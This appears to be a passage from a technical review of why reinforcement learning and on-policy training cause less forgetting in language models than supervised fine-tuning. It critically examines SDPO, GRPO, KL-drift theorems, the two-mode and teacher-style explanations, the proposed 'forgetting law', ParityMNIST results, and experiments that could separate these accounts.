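After training on a single domain, SDPO improved other abilities more than GRPO did in three cases out of four. Much of this advantage comes from large gains on AIME, a mathematics competition. Without AIME, SDPO with the frozen teacher still beats GRPO in those three cases, but SDPO with the 5% teacher falls behind GRPO after programming training. The averages also hide some consistent losses. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores fell by 4.6 to 7.1 points with the fast-moving teacher and by 1.3 to 4.2 with the frozen one, but never by more than 0.7 with GRPO. Wang and colleagues observe that SDPO did the most harm on benchmarks that were moderately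 different from the training data. Their explanation is that such tasks are similar enough for the training to change how the model handles them, but too different to benefit.

Training in sequence gave a much worse result. With the frozen teacher, SDPO raised the mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4% in the first stage, well above GRPO's 44.7%, but the score had fallen to 34.4% by the end of the sequence. Tool use fell from 48.9% before training to 9.9%, and scores for logic and general knowledge also ended below their starting points. With the 5% teacher, SDPO's scores collapsed after the third stage and stayed near zero. GRPO learned less at each stage but finished above the starting model in every category.

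How quickly the teacher is updated explains part of this. A teacher that follows the student closely picks up its mistakes and mannerisms, then trains the student to repeat them. In mathematics training, the 5% teacher left the model with an average of 65.3% on five benchmarks, below its starting 67.4%. Wang and colleagues then moved the teacher by the same total amount in one jump every ten steps, keeping it fixed in between, and the average rose to 71.8%. Replacing the teacher completely with the current student every ten steps raised it slightly further, to 72.9%. The teacher could therefore be quite recent, provided it stayed fixed long enough for the student to learn from it. Hübotter and colleagues had seen a milder version of this problem, in which SDPO eventually diverged when the teacher was always the current student.

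Adding the model's written reasoning to the targets also worsened forgetting in the sequence. It helped on tool use, where the reasoning is short and follows a fixed structure. In mathematics and science, most reasoning tokens have little to do with whether the answer is right, but the student learned to copy them anyway.

On this evidence, a model trained on several domains in turn forgets more with dense teacher targets than with a correctness reward, most of all when the teacher changes at every step or the targets include long reasoning. With a stable teacher and a single domain, dense targets often cause no more forgetting than the reward. A model trained with SDFT kept its skills across three tasks in sequence, which suggests that sequential training need not be harmful when the teacher sees an expert demonstration, but that experiment had one fewer stage and no GRPO run for comparison.

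Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the difference. Suppose the teacher's answers are correct with probability $\alpha$. Among all distributions with that success rate, the one closest to the starting model $P_0$ keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, does the same for the wrong ones, and changes only the balance between them. Call it $Q^\dagger$, and the teacher's distribution $P_B$. Then

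$$\mathrm{KL}[P_B\,\|\,P_0] = \mathrm{KL}[Q^\dagger\,\|\,P_0] + \mathrm{KL}[P_B\,\|\,Q^\dagger].$$

The identity holds because the ratio of $Q^\dagger$ to $P_0$ takes one value for all correct answers and another for all wrong ones. The average of its logarithm therefore depends only on the success rate, which $P_B$ and $Q^\dagger$ share. The last term is the extra drift, and it is zero only if the teacher has no preferences beyond correctness. If the starting model is right 10% of the time and the teacher 90%, the necessary drift is 1.76. Suppose the teacher also always uses one of two layouts that the starting model used equally often, and that layout has nothing to do with solving the problem. The drift then rises by 0.69, to 2.45.

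A correctness reward scores the two layouts equally, so it doesn't train the model to abandon either. This is probably the strongest argument that the reward protects prior behaviour, but it applies only to behaviour that doesn't affect the reward. A reward that favoured unsafe answers would train the model towards them. The theorem also doesn't show that GRPO reaches $Q^\dagger$ in practice, since a model can pick up habits by chance from a limited number of samples.

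Some of SDPO's extra movement seems unnecessary. Wang and colleagues took the model SDPO had trained on mathematics, kept only the sixteen strongest directions of change in each weight matrix, and applied them at half strength. Its AIME score fell from 56.4% to 50.2%, still well above GRPO's 44.7%. Its score on logic puzzles recovered from 74.5% to 79.4%, close to the 81.6% it scored before training. The average drop in score outside mathematics shrank from 0.9 points to 0.1.

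## Why would sampling from the current model limit forgetting?

Models that train on their own recent answers usually forget less, but experiments haven't yet shown why. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy RL changes a model's answers about as little as the new task allows. Chen and colleagues argue that RL shifts the part of the model's output that concerns the new task and leaves the rest in place. Both ideas are plausible, but the supporting mathematics and simulations are weaker evidence than they first appear.

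### Keeping only the correct answers

Suppose a model answers a prompt wrongly 60% of the time, with correct answer A 30% of the time, and with correct answer B 10%. If we sample many answers and throw away the wrong ones, 75% of what remains is A and 25% is B. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other distribution with perfect accuracy is closer to the original model.

To see why, let $p$ be the model's distribution, $S$ the set of correct answers and $p(S)$ their total probability. Any distribution $q$ with perfect accuracy puts all its probability on $S$, and for a correct answer $p(y) = p(S)\,p(y \mid S)$. Therefore

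$$\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p] = \sum_{y \in S} q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(S)\,p(y \mid S)} = \mathrm{KL}\left[q\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid S)\right] + \log\frac{1}{p(S)}.$$

The last term is the same for every $q$, and the other term is zero only when $q$ equals $p(\cdot \mid S)$, the filtered distribution. Any $q$ with perfect accuracy therefore has a KL divergence from $p$ of at least $\log(1/p(S))$, and the filtered distribution attains this minimum.

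In the example, the minimum KL divergence is $\ln 2.5$, or 0.92 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). Training on labels that are always B leads to a distribution with a divergence of $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. The extra 1.39 nats come from preferring B to the original mixture of correct answers, which doesn't improve accuracy. SFT on another author's answers can add unnecessary divergence in the same way, even if every label is correct.

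### From filtering to policy gradient

REINFORCE repeats this filtering at every step. With rewards of 0 and 1, its average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right] = \pi(S)\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid S)}\left[\nabla\log\pi(y)\right].$$

The right-hand side is the SFT gradient on the filtered answers, multiplied by the model's success rate $\pi(S)$. Each update moves the model towards whichever perfectly accurate distribution is nearest to it at that point, whereas supplied labels give SFT a fixed target, however far it is from the model. The multiplier also makes RL's steps smaller. On a prompt that the model solves 40% of the time, the RL gradient is 40% as large as the SFT gradient on the same filtered answers.

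To turn this into a theorem, Shenfeld and colleagues replace the single gradient step with a complete fit. Let $P^*$ be the set of distributions with perfect accuracy and $\Pi$ the set of policies that the model can represent. The idealised algorithm alternates between

$$q_t = \arg\min_{q \in P^*}\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,\pi_t] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\mathrm{KL}[q_t\,\|\,\pi].$$

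According to the theorem, this converges to the policy with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_0]$ among those in both sets. The theorem assumes a binary reward, at least one policy in $\Pi$ with perfect accuracy, and fits that are either exact or have errors with a finite sum. The main text also requires $\Pi$ to be a convex family, in which averaging two policies always gives another member, but the proof instead uses an exponential family, in which the same holds for averages of log-probabilities after rescaling. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form an exponential family, which may prevent exact convergence.

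Two of the assumptions also conflict. The proof requires every policy in the family to give every answer some probability, but a policy that sometimes gives wrong answers can't have perfect accuracy. The assumptions are compatible only in the limit, as the probability of a wrong answer approaches zero, where the conclusion can fail.

Suppose an answer has two parts, the model chooses them independently, and the reward is 1 if at least one part is right. The model starts with a 60% chance of getting the first part right and a 30% chance for the second. The closest policy with perfect accuracy always gets the first part right and leaves the second at 30%. Its KL divergence from the starting model is $\ln(1/0.6)$, or 0.51 nats. But discarding the failures and fitting the model to the remaining answers raises both chances by the same factor, to 83% and 42%. Repeating these two steps without sampling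 error takes the chances to 100% and 50%, where the KL divergence from the starting model is 0.60 nats.

Small gradient steps can also miss the closest solution. This happens if the three-answer model has one adjustable score per answer, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. An average policy-gradient step raises each correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so A's score rises faster than B's. When the model reaches 99% accuracy, it answers A 95% of the time and B 4%, whereas the closest policy with that accuracy would answer A 74% of the time and B 25%. With further training, B's probability gradually falls toward zero. The theorem's condition on errors fails because the gap between each step and a complete fit shrinks too slowly for the sum of the gaps to stay finite.

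Both examples are consistent with the basic intuition that RL tends to settle on correct answers the model already favoured, even if it doesn't find the closest solution. Always answering A gives a KL divergence of 1.20 nats from the original model, which is more than the minimum of 0.92 but only about half the divergence from always answering B. This tendency may be enough to explain why RL moves the model less than SFT on someone else's answers.

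The theorem also measures distance as $\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_0]$, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues report drift as $\mathrm{KL}[\pi_0\,\|\,\pi]$. If the starting model ever gives a wrong answer, the reported measure is infinite for every policy with perfect accuracy, so it can't be used to rank those policies. For a policy with 99% accuracy, both measures are smallest when the correct answers keep their original proportions, though only the reported one grows without limit as the probability of B approaches zero. The mismatch may not matter much in practice, since the two measures predicted forgetting almost equally well in the toy experiment with digits and clothes.

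### A fixed sample of the model's own answers

In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, Self-SFT drifted much further than GRPO and forgot far more. After training on IFEval, the smallest Llama model had a KL drift of 52.4 with Self-SFT, 61.1 with SFT on the larger model's answers and 2.6 with GRPO. Across the two smaller models and three tasks, Self-SFT drifted roughly 7 to 26 times as far as GRPO. Yet Self-SFT should work very well if filtered answers are the ideal target. With unlimited data, its target in the example would be exactly 75% A and 25% B, and it would pull the model back if the ratio drifted, which policy gradient does not do.

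Repeated training on a few sampled answers, the likely cause of Self-SFT's forgetting, could also account for this drift. If a dataset has $k$ different answers to a prompt, the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives each of them a probability of $1/k$ and never writes anything else. The KL divergence of that memorised distribution from the starting model is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{1}{p(y_i)} - \log k.$$

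Suppose each answer has 100 tokens, and the starting model gave each token a probability of about 60%, or roughly 0.5 nats of surprise. Memorising five such answers would then produce a KL divergence of about 48 nats from the starting model. Keeping only correct answers produces a divergence of less than one nat if the model solves the prompt 40% of the time. Two passes over the data won't make a model fully memorise the answers, but minimising the loss keeps moving it in that direction, and the correctness filter doesn't prevent this.

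On-policy training avoids this because it rarely repeats an answer. A batch may still push the model towards some accidental wording, but the next batch contains different wording. Fresh samples can therefore reduce forgetting even if they don't improve the target. This would also explain why SFT on stored answers from an RL model did no harm in the toy experiment, where each answer was a single digit, so there was no wording to memorise.

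Thinking Machines Lab found that SFT on Qwen3-32B's own outputs lowered its IFEval score, even though a model's own outputs should, on average, give it nothing new to learn. The lab attributes the drop to noise in the updates, which moves the model slightly, so that the fixed dataset no longer matches it and training becomes increasingly off-policy. But this mismatch shouldn't be harmful by itself, because enough data from the starting model would pull the model back to where it began. The harm more likely comes from a limited sample, or from steps large enough to overshoot.

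One could test this by drawing hundreds of answers per prompt from the starting model and training on each answer once, at several learning rates. If Self-SFT then forgot as little as GRPO at equal accuracy, the small, repeated sample would explain its extra forgetting. If it still forgot much more, sampling from the model as it changes would have to limit forgetting for some other reason.

### Old and new behaviour as two modes

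The second explanation starts from the puzzle that RL forgets less than SFT even though their training objectives suggest the opposite. SFT minimises the forward KL, which becomes very large if the model almost never produces something that the target distribution contains, so it encourages the model to cover the whole target. RL minimises the reverse KL, which becomes large if the model produces things that the target almost never contains. A model can keep the reverse KL fairly low by concentrating on one mode (a cluster of likely outputs) and dropping the others, which would mean more forgetting.

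Chen and colleagues examine the puzzle in a simulation where each output is a single number. The target distribution combines two bell curves. One is centred at −3, represents the old behaviour and holds three quarters of the probability. The other is narrower, is centred at 3.5, and represents the new task with the remaining quarter. They measure how much the model overlaps each curve, on a scale from 0 to 1, and train until the overlap with the new curve has risen by 0.9.

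When the model is a single bell curve that starts near the old behaviour, SFT forgets slightly less than RL, as the usual reasoning predicts. SFT loses 0.64 of the overlap with the old behaviour, and RL loses 0.70. A single curve can cover both the old and new behaviour only by widening, and minimising the forward KL, as SFT does, widens it a little more.

The result reverses when the model has two curves, one at −3.5 with 75% of its probability and another at 0.5 with 25%. RL moves the smaller curve to 3.5 and leaves the larger one almost unchanged. SFT loses 0.12 of the old overlap because it moves probability from the old curve to cover the new one. Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble this case because they already have many distinct behaviours.

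RL's advantage in the simulation depends on how far the model's smaller curve has to move. In the main run, that curve starts 3 units from its destination, but at distances of 4 to 6 units, RL also begins to forget. This fits the results of Luo and colleagues, who found much larger losses when they chose tasks that the starting model handled badly.

The choice of learning rates weakens this comparison, and the same problem affects experiments on real models. SFT's rate was 0.15 in the run where it forgot, compared with 0.01 for RL. When SFT also used 0.01, it failed to learn the new mode within 1,000 steps. Chen and colleagues tried only these two rates for SFT, so the simulation doesn't show whether SFT would have learned the new mode with less forgetting at a rate in between.

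The one-curve and two-curve simulations also seem to use different targets for RL. A single curve that already sits on the old behaviour would barely move if its target were the full mixture, so its target must have been the new curve alone. With two curves, RL left the old one in place, so the target must have included it. Otherwise both curves would have been pulled towards the new one. The reversal may therefore be due as much to the change of target as to the number of modes.

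### When the target includes the old behaviour

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove theorems about the two-mode picture in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*. Let $w$ be the share of probability that the model gives to the old behaviour and $\alpha$ the share it should keep. Even a model that represents the old behaviour perfectly can forget it if $w$ falls to zero.

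SFT on new data alone has exactly this effect. If the two behaviours never produce the same output, the loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q] = \log\frac{1}{1-w} + \mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_{\text{new}}],$$

where $q$ is the model and $q_{\text{new}}$ its version of the new behaviour. With $w$ at 0.75, the first term is 1.39 nats, and the model can remove it only by giving up the old behaviour entirely. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that the same happens when the behaviours overlap, as long as they are not identical. Mixing old examples into the data solves the problem in theory. If 10% of the training data is old, the best value of $w$ is 0.1.

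For RL, they study the reverse KL from the model to the full mixture, and prove that its minimum is at $w = \alpha$. They also prove that the old curve barely moves if it is already in the right place. Only outputs that could belong to either behaviour can move it, and the probability of confusing the two behaviours is at most proportional to $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the curves in standard deviations. This factor is 0.61 at a distance of 2, 0.14 at 4 and 0.01 at 6.

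However, RL keeps the old behaviour here because its target includes that behaviour. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, point out that the forward KL in this comparison fits new data, while the reverse KL fits a mixture that includes old behaviour, so the result depends on the targets as well as the direction of the divergence. To make RL's target equal the mixture, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan choose a reward that is high for any output the reference model produces too rarely compared with the mixture. An ordinary correctness reward is not designed to preserve unrelated behaviour in this way.

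Their analysis of other methods lets us separate the target from the source of the samples. TTT-Discover is an RL method that trains a model while it works on a single hard problem, with a KL penalty towards a reference model. OAPL trains on answers from a frozen reference model, and its target is that model's distribution reweighted by reward. The table shows how much weight each method's optimum gives the old behaviour.

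| Method | Source of samples | Do the target or penalty preserve old behaviour? | Old weight at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on new data | New data | No | 0 |
| SFT with a share $\lambda$ of old data | New and old data | Yes | $\lambda$ |
| Reverse KL to the mixture | Current model | Yes | $\alpha$ |
| TTT-Discover, no penalty | Current model | No | 0, if new behaviour earns more |
| TTT-Discover, strong penalty | Current model | Yes | Above 0 |
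| OAPL | Frozen reference model | Yes | Above 0 |

In this model, sampling from the current policy is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping the old behaviour. TTT-Discover samples on-policy but still loses the old behaviour if there is no penalty. When the two behaviours overlap, the penalty must exceed a certain threshold to preserve any of the old weight. OAPL retains some old weight although its samples come from a frozen model. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find that SFT also protects the old curve from moving, so this protection doesn't distinguish RL from SFT. They consider it unimportant for SFT only because the old weight vanishes.

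The standard RL objective leads to the same conclusion. If the new behaviour earns a reward of 1 and the old behaviour earns 0, the optimum multiplies the old behaviour's odds by $e^{-1/\beta}$. With the beta of 0.05 that Chen and colleagues used, odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the old behaviour would fall to about 6 in a billion. The two-mode theory therefore predicts almost complete forgetting from penalised GRPO at the optimum, and complete forgetting without the penalty. In the experiments, GRPO mostly forgot very little with or without the penalty.

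One reason for this failure is that the theory doesn't represent prompts. A model loses nothing of value if it stops giving other kinds of answers to Countdown puzzles, as long as it still responds to other prompts as before. The old weight could instead stand for how readily the model treats an unfamiliar prompt as one of its old tasks. Chen and colleagues draw on earlier work proposing that models forget by misidentifying the task, and SFT's fall to a 0% win rate in open-ended chat looks like an example. But the theory would then have to explain why rewarding RL for solving Countdown puzzles doesn't cause the same error.

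Another possible reason is that the theorems describe the end of training, whereas real runs stop much earlier. If RL reduces the old weight more slowly than SFT while learning the new task equally well, it could forget less in practice even if both methods would eventually reach the same result. The theorems don't establish this difference in speed.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also identify a risk in on-policy sampling, even with the right target. If the model produces the old behaviour only 1% of the time, a batch of 64 samples has a 53% chance of containing none of it, so many updates depend only on new behaviour. Replaying old examples as 5% of the samples lowers that chance to 2%. A correction for the altered sampling keeps the average update the same, so replay makes training less erratic here without changing what the model learns.

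### Interference from a teacher's style

Neither theory shows how training on one set of prompts damages answers to another. Liang and colleagues study this in a small classification model. The correct answer to each prompt has one of two meanings, and the model can express each meaning in several ways, much as "4" and "four" are both correct answers to 2 + 2. The same rule determines the correct meaning in every task, but the prompts differ between tasks in features irrelevant to that rule. The SFT teacher always gives the correct meaning but uses some expressions more often than others, while the RL reward depends only on the meaning.

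The model scores each expression by a weighted sum of the prompt's features and gives the expression with the highest score. When the teacher has a favourite expression, SFT raises its score partly by increasing that expression's weights on features that are merely common in the new task's prompts. If an old prompt has the same features, the model may then give the favourite expression even though it has the wrong meaning. The teacher's preference for one wording can therefore cause wrong answers on old prompts even though every training label is correct.

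RL avoids this if the model starts with no preference among expressions of the same meaning. All correct expressions then have the same probability and earn the same reward, so the average update doesn't favour any of them. Liang and colleagues prove that, under this condition, SFT makes errors on a previously mastered task for at least some period of training, while RL makes none. The proof requires the irrelevant features to have a nonzero average in the new task and the teacher's preference to be stronger for one meaning than for the other. It also assumes averages over unlimited prompts and RL gradients that account for every possible answer.

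In simulations, they trained the model on eight tasks in sequence, with six expressions for each meaning. When they closely approximated those unlimited averages, RL forgot nothing at any learning rate they tried, while SFT forgot something at every rate. With only 25 prompts per task, RL also forgot, but less than SFT at every matched learning rate. Under the close approximation, the difference between RL and SFT disappeared when the teacher had no preferences or the irrelevant features averaged zero.

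This explanation has an advantage over the two-mode theory because it doesn't require a KL penalty or a target that includes the old behaviour. It also gives a concrete reason why correct answers from another author could be harmful. But a pretrained language model already prefers some expressions to others. The RL update of Liang and colleagues, applied to a single prompt, is the same one that led the three-answer model to abandon B. So RL doesn't teach the model a teacher's preferences, but it can strengthen the model's own, which may interfere with old tasks in the same way.

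The damage from SFT is also temporary in this model. With small enough steps, continued SFT on the new task eventually removes the errors on both tasks, because the same rule determines the correct meaning in each. Solving Countdown puzzles and refusing dangerous requests share no such rule, so there is no reason to expect more Countdown training to restore a model's refusals.

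## Is distance from the starting model the real cause?

On-policy training tends to leave a model close to where it started, and that closeness may be the whole reason it forgets less. If so, sampling from the current model does not protect old abilities directly. Any method with the same KL drift would forget the same amount, including SFT on another author's answers. Shenfeld and colleagues propose this as an "empirical forgetting law", in which the amount a model forgets depends on

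$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\right]\Big].$$

The average covers only prompts from the new task, so a developer can compute the drift without any data on old abilities. But it isn't obvious why a change in how a model answers chemistry questions should predict how well it still writes code.

### The ParityMNIST experiments

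RL on language models takes a lot of compute and is hard to run to convergence, so Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the law relating forgetting to distance from the starting model in their toy task with digits and clothes, ParityMNIST. The network has three layers and ten possible output labels. Its input is a small image plus a number, 1 for a digit and −1 for an item of clothing. They pretrained it on 500 images of each kind. The label for each digit was a random digit of the same parity, so the starting model learned to spread its answers over several correct labels.

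The digit experiment compared GRPO, GRPO with a KL penalty, and SFT on three sets of labels. In the first set, every even digit had the label 0 and every odd digit the label 1. In the second, even digits were randomly labelled either 0 or 4, and odd digits either 1 or 5. The third was an "oracle" set, designed to minimise drift. Each method was trained at 15 learning rates from 0.000003 to 0.001, with two learning-rate schedules and one or two passes over the data, which makes 60 combinations of settings. The total of about 500 runs per method also counts checkpoints saved during training, so the data points are far from independent.

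A single quadratic curve relating forgetting to drift fitted the RL and SFT runs together with an R² of 0.96, which means that it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The two arbitrary sets of SFT labels produced different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but their runs fell on the same curve. Other measures of change predicted forgetting less well:

| Measure of change | R² |
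|---|---|
| KL drift, averaged over the starting model's answers | 0.96 |
| KL drift, averaged over the trained model's answers | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Squared (L2) distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Weight change, L2 weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Change in activations, L1 | 0.52 |
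| Change in activations, L2 | 0.55 |

KL drift differs greatly from changes inside the network. Shenfeld and colleagues found that some models forgot little after large weight changes, while others forgot a lot after small ones. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, had the same problem when they looked for early warnings of forgetting in language models. Neither the size of the parameter change nor the loss on the new task distinguished the runs that forgot catastrophically from those that didn't.

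Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the idea that RL forgets less because it changes fewer parameters. They traced the sparse updates to bfloat16, a number format so coarse that small changes to a parameter are lost in rounding. When they trained in a more precise format, the updates were no longer sparse, but the models performed identically.

The table omits KL drift on images of clothes, the most direct rival predictor. Measuring it is impractical for a language model with many old abilities, but it would have been easy here. The Fisher-weighted weight change approximates this drift, but only for small changes. *CFA* reports that within about 120 updates, RL training had changed the model too much for such an approximation to be reliable. The 0.58 is therefore weak evidence of how well drift on clothes would have predicted forgetting.

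In the language-model experiments, the same kind of fit had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to noise in their estimates and note that the errors average zero, but this is true of any ordinary least-squares fit that includes a constant. It would be more useful to check whether RL models forget less than SFT models at the same distance from the starting model.

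Later work has found similar correlations. *TMS* (2026) reports that methods that drift more on new-task prompts also forget more, with SFT high on both measures and GRPO low on both. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), safety and helpfulness scores fell as drift grew, across mild and aggressive fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues assume the law when they argue that a teacher's extra drift causes extra forgetting, so their argument is not independent evidence for it.

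### Labels chosen to minimise drift

If drift determines forgetting, SFT on correct labels chosen to minimize drift should do at least as well as RL. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated oracle labels from the starting model's probabilities. For each image, they found the distribution that was always correct and otherwise as close as possible to the starting model. They did this by removing the wrong labels and keeping the correct ones in their original proportions, as in the theorem on KL-minimal solutions.

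Suppose the starting model, given a 4, assigns a probability of 19% to each even digit and 1% to each odd digit. The oracle assigns 20% to each even digit, and its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.05. Always answering 0 is equally accurate but has a divergence of 1.66.

SFT on the oracle labels kept more of the network's accuracy on clothes than RL did, and gave the best trade-off of any method tested. This is the strongest evidence that on-policy sampling is not necessary, because the label distribution was fixed before training began and did not change with the model. The SFT runs all used the same loss, and all three sets of labels were fully correct, so the choice of labels alone moved SFT from worse than RL to better. The earlier finding that SFT can match RL by copying a trained RL model's answers is weaker evidence, because on-policy training produced those answers.

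The result is less conclusive about whether drift itself causes forgetting, because oracle labels also lack the arbitrary preferences of the other two sets, such as always choosing 0. In the model of Liang and colleagues, a teacher's preference among correct answers damages old tasks by strengthening features those tasks share. Their explanation and the drift explanation both predict that oracle labels will do well.

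The same benefit is also hard to get in a language model. Self-SFT, the nearest equivalent, forgets a great deal, probably because it trains repeatedly on a small sample of answers. This is consistent with the law, because Self-SFT also drifts far from the starting model.

How much RL forgets on ParityMNIST depends on the starting model. *CFA* describes a version in which the network saw only clothes during pretraining. GRPO then learned the digit task almost perfectly, but accuracy on clothes fell from 88.7% to 16.7%. To avoid forgetting, RL may need a starting model that already gives some sensible answers to the new task, so that a good solution is nearby.

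### Runs that don't fit the law

Chen and colleagues checked the law on their two smaller language models and estimated drift from 100 evaluation examples per task. The table shows drift in nats and the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

| Model and target task | Self-SFT drift | Self-SFT drop | SFT drift | SFT drop | GRPO drift | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
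| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1254.7 | 24.2 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

GRPO has the least drift and the least forgetting in every row, as the law predicts. Drift is much less useful for comparing the two kinds of SFT, because it correctly predicts which one forgets more only on IFEval. On MMLU, SFT drifts further than Self-SFT in both models but forgets less. On Countdown, the kind that drifts further also forgets less, although for Llama the difference in forgetting is only about a point.

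The Qwen Countdown runs are the hardest to reconcile with the law. Their drops differ by ten points, even though their drifts differ by only about 6%, which could easily be estimation error with so few examples. If equal drift meant equal forgetting, the drops should have been nearly the same.

Across all 18 runs, the correlation between drift and forgetting is 0.52. This somewhat understates the relationship, because drift is far larger on Countdown than on the other tasks, so those runs dominate the calculation. Using the logarithm of drift raises the correlation to 0.62. But much of the correlation comes from the contrast between GRPO and everything else. Without the GRPO runs, the correlation on the original scale falls to 0.37. Chen and colleagues conclude that the relationship between drift and forgetting is not fully understood, which seems right. Repeating the runs would help show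 how many of these reversals are noise.

Nie measured drift differently and found a wider mismatch. He sampled partial answers from each trained model and measured how far simple features of their wording had moved from the starting model's. The table shows this distance and the average share of the original TruthfulQA and MMLU scores that each model kept.

| Training of Qwen3-0.6B | Distance | Scores kept (%) |
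|---|---|---|
| Mild SFT | 0.00956 | 100.1 |
| Harsh SFT | 0.01093 | 82.6 |
| On-policy distillation from the harsh SFT model | 0.01092 | 95.2 |
| On-policy RL | 0.01098 | 99.0 |
| On-policy distillation from the mild SFT model | 0.01470 | 98.1 |

Harsh SFT, RL and distillation from the harsh SFT model moved the model almost exactly the same distance from its starting point, but one method lost 17% of the model's earlier scores and another lost 1%. The model that moved furthest lost 2%. Nie concludes that forgetting depends on which partial answers the model learns to continue, and not only on how far it moves.

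These results count against using any measure of distance, but not directly against the KL law. Two models can use similar words and still give them very different probabilities, or reach different conclusions. Nie also trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, instead of the whole model. Measuring KL drift in the same five models would test the KL law much better.

### What the correlation shows about cause

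Drift on new-task prompts can't directly cause forgetting. If training changes how a model solves Countdown puzzles and also makes it worse at refusing dangerous requests, the same parameter updates cause both changes. The useful question is whether reducing drift on the new task also reliably reduces forgetting.

A correlation across many runs can't settle whether distance causes forgetting, because the learning rate affects both. Larger updates usually change a model's answers more, both on the new task and elsewhere. In the distillation experiments of Piskorz and colleagues, average scores on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower of two learning rates and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. The ParityMNIST learning rates differ by a factor of more than 300, and many of the data points are earlier and later checkpoints of the same run. Almost any measure of change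 would tend to rise with forgetting under those conditions.

Other evidence also supports the law, however. Weight change should also rise with the learning rate, but it predicted forgetting poorly, and the learning rate alone can't explain why different labels and training methods fell on the same curve. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that individual updates that changed the network's answers to digits more tended to point in a direction that increased its error on clothes. They measured harm to the old task using only the update's direction, so step size alone can't explain the link. But both quantities could still change together during training.

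Drift on new-task prompts may predict forgetting because it is usually a proxy for drift on old-task prompts. Luo and colleagues' bound on old-task loss depends on old-task drift, and they argue that new-task drift can replace it only when the tasks are similar enough. They also measured drift on earlier tasks directly. Their CPO method, which reduced forgetting, kept this drift well below that of the GSPO baseline, especially late in the task sequence.

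*CFA* offers a way to express how well one set of prompts stands in for another. For a small parameter change $\Delta$, drift on a set of prompts is approximately proportional to $\Delta^\top G\,\Delta$, where the matrix $G$ describes how sensitive the model's answers to those prompts are. The important quantity is the largest ratio

$$\kappa = \max_{\Delta \in S}\;\frac{\Delta^\top G_{\text{old}}\,\Delta}{\Delta^\top G_{\text{measured}}\,\Delta},$$

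where $S$ contains the directions in which training moves the parameters. Drift on the old task is then at most $\kappa$ times the drift on the measured prompts. If training can change old answers without affecting the measured ones, $\kappa$ is infinite and a small measured drift guarantees nothing.

This suggests why the law could hold well in some experiments and poorly in others. Training methods that move the parameters in similar directions would have similar ratios of old-task to new-task drift, so they would fall on one curve. Llama could drift further under SFT on MMLU than under Self-SFT and still forget less, if SFT on MMLU moved its parameters in directions that mattered less to its other abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why larger shifts on the new task disrupt earlier knowledge.

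### Experiments that would separate the explanations

One way to test the law is to train a model with SFT on another author's answers, adding a KL penalty on new-task prompts until its drift and target accuracy match those of an RL model. If the SFT model still forgot more, on-policy training would have to protect old abilities in some way that new-task drift doesn't capture. If the two forgot equally across several tasks, the law would be much more convincing.

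*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that adding a KL penalty to SFT with a coefficient of 0.01 almost eliminated forgetting, but the model learned somewhat less. At 0.001, the model learned slightly more than with standard fine-tuning and forgot less, though the remaining forgetting was significant. In RL, Lou and colleagues' bonus for low-drift answers also reduced forgetting. Reducing drift can therefore help, but neither result shows that models with equal drift forget equally.

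A second experiment would separate drift on new-task prompts from drift elsewhere. Two models could train on the same answers at the same learning rate, one with a penalty for drifting from the starting model on new-task prompts and the other with a penalty for drifting on unrelated text. Giving the answers an unfamiliar layout would sharpen the contrast, because the second model would have to drift on the new task without its answers becoming more accurate. If that model still kept its old abilities, drift on new-task prompts would be only an indicator of forgetting, not its cause.

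*CFA* comes closest to this test. Its method, content-free anchoring, penalises changes in the model's predictions on sequences of random tokens, which are unrelated to the new task or any particular old one. On the modified ParityMNIST task, a network with random anchors still had 86.4% accuracy on clothes after learning the digits almost perfectly. Twelve alternatives that changed the optimiser or restricted parameter movement did much worse, and the best of them kept about half.

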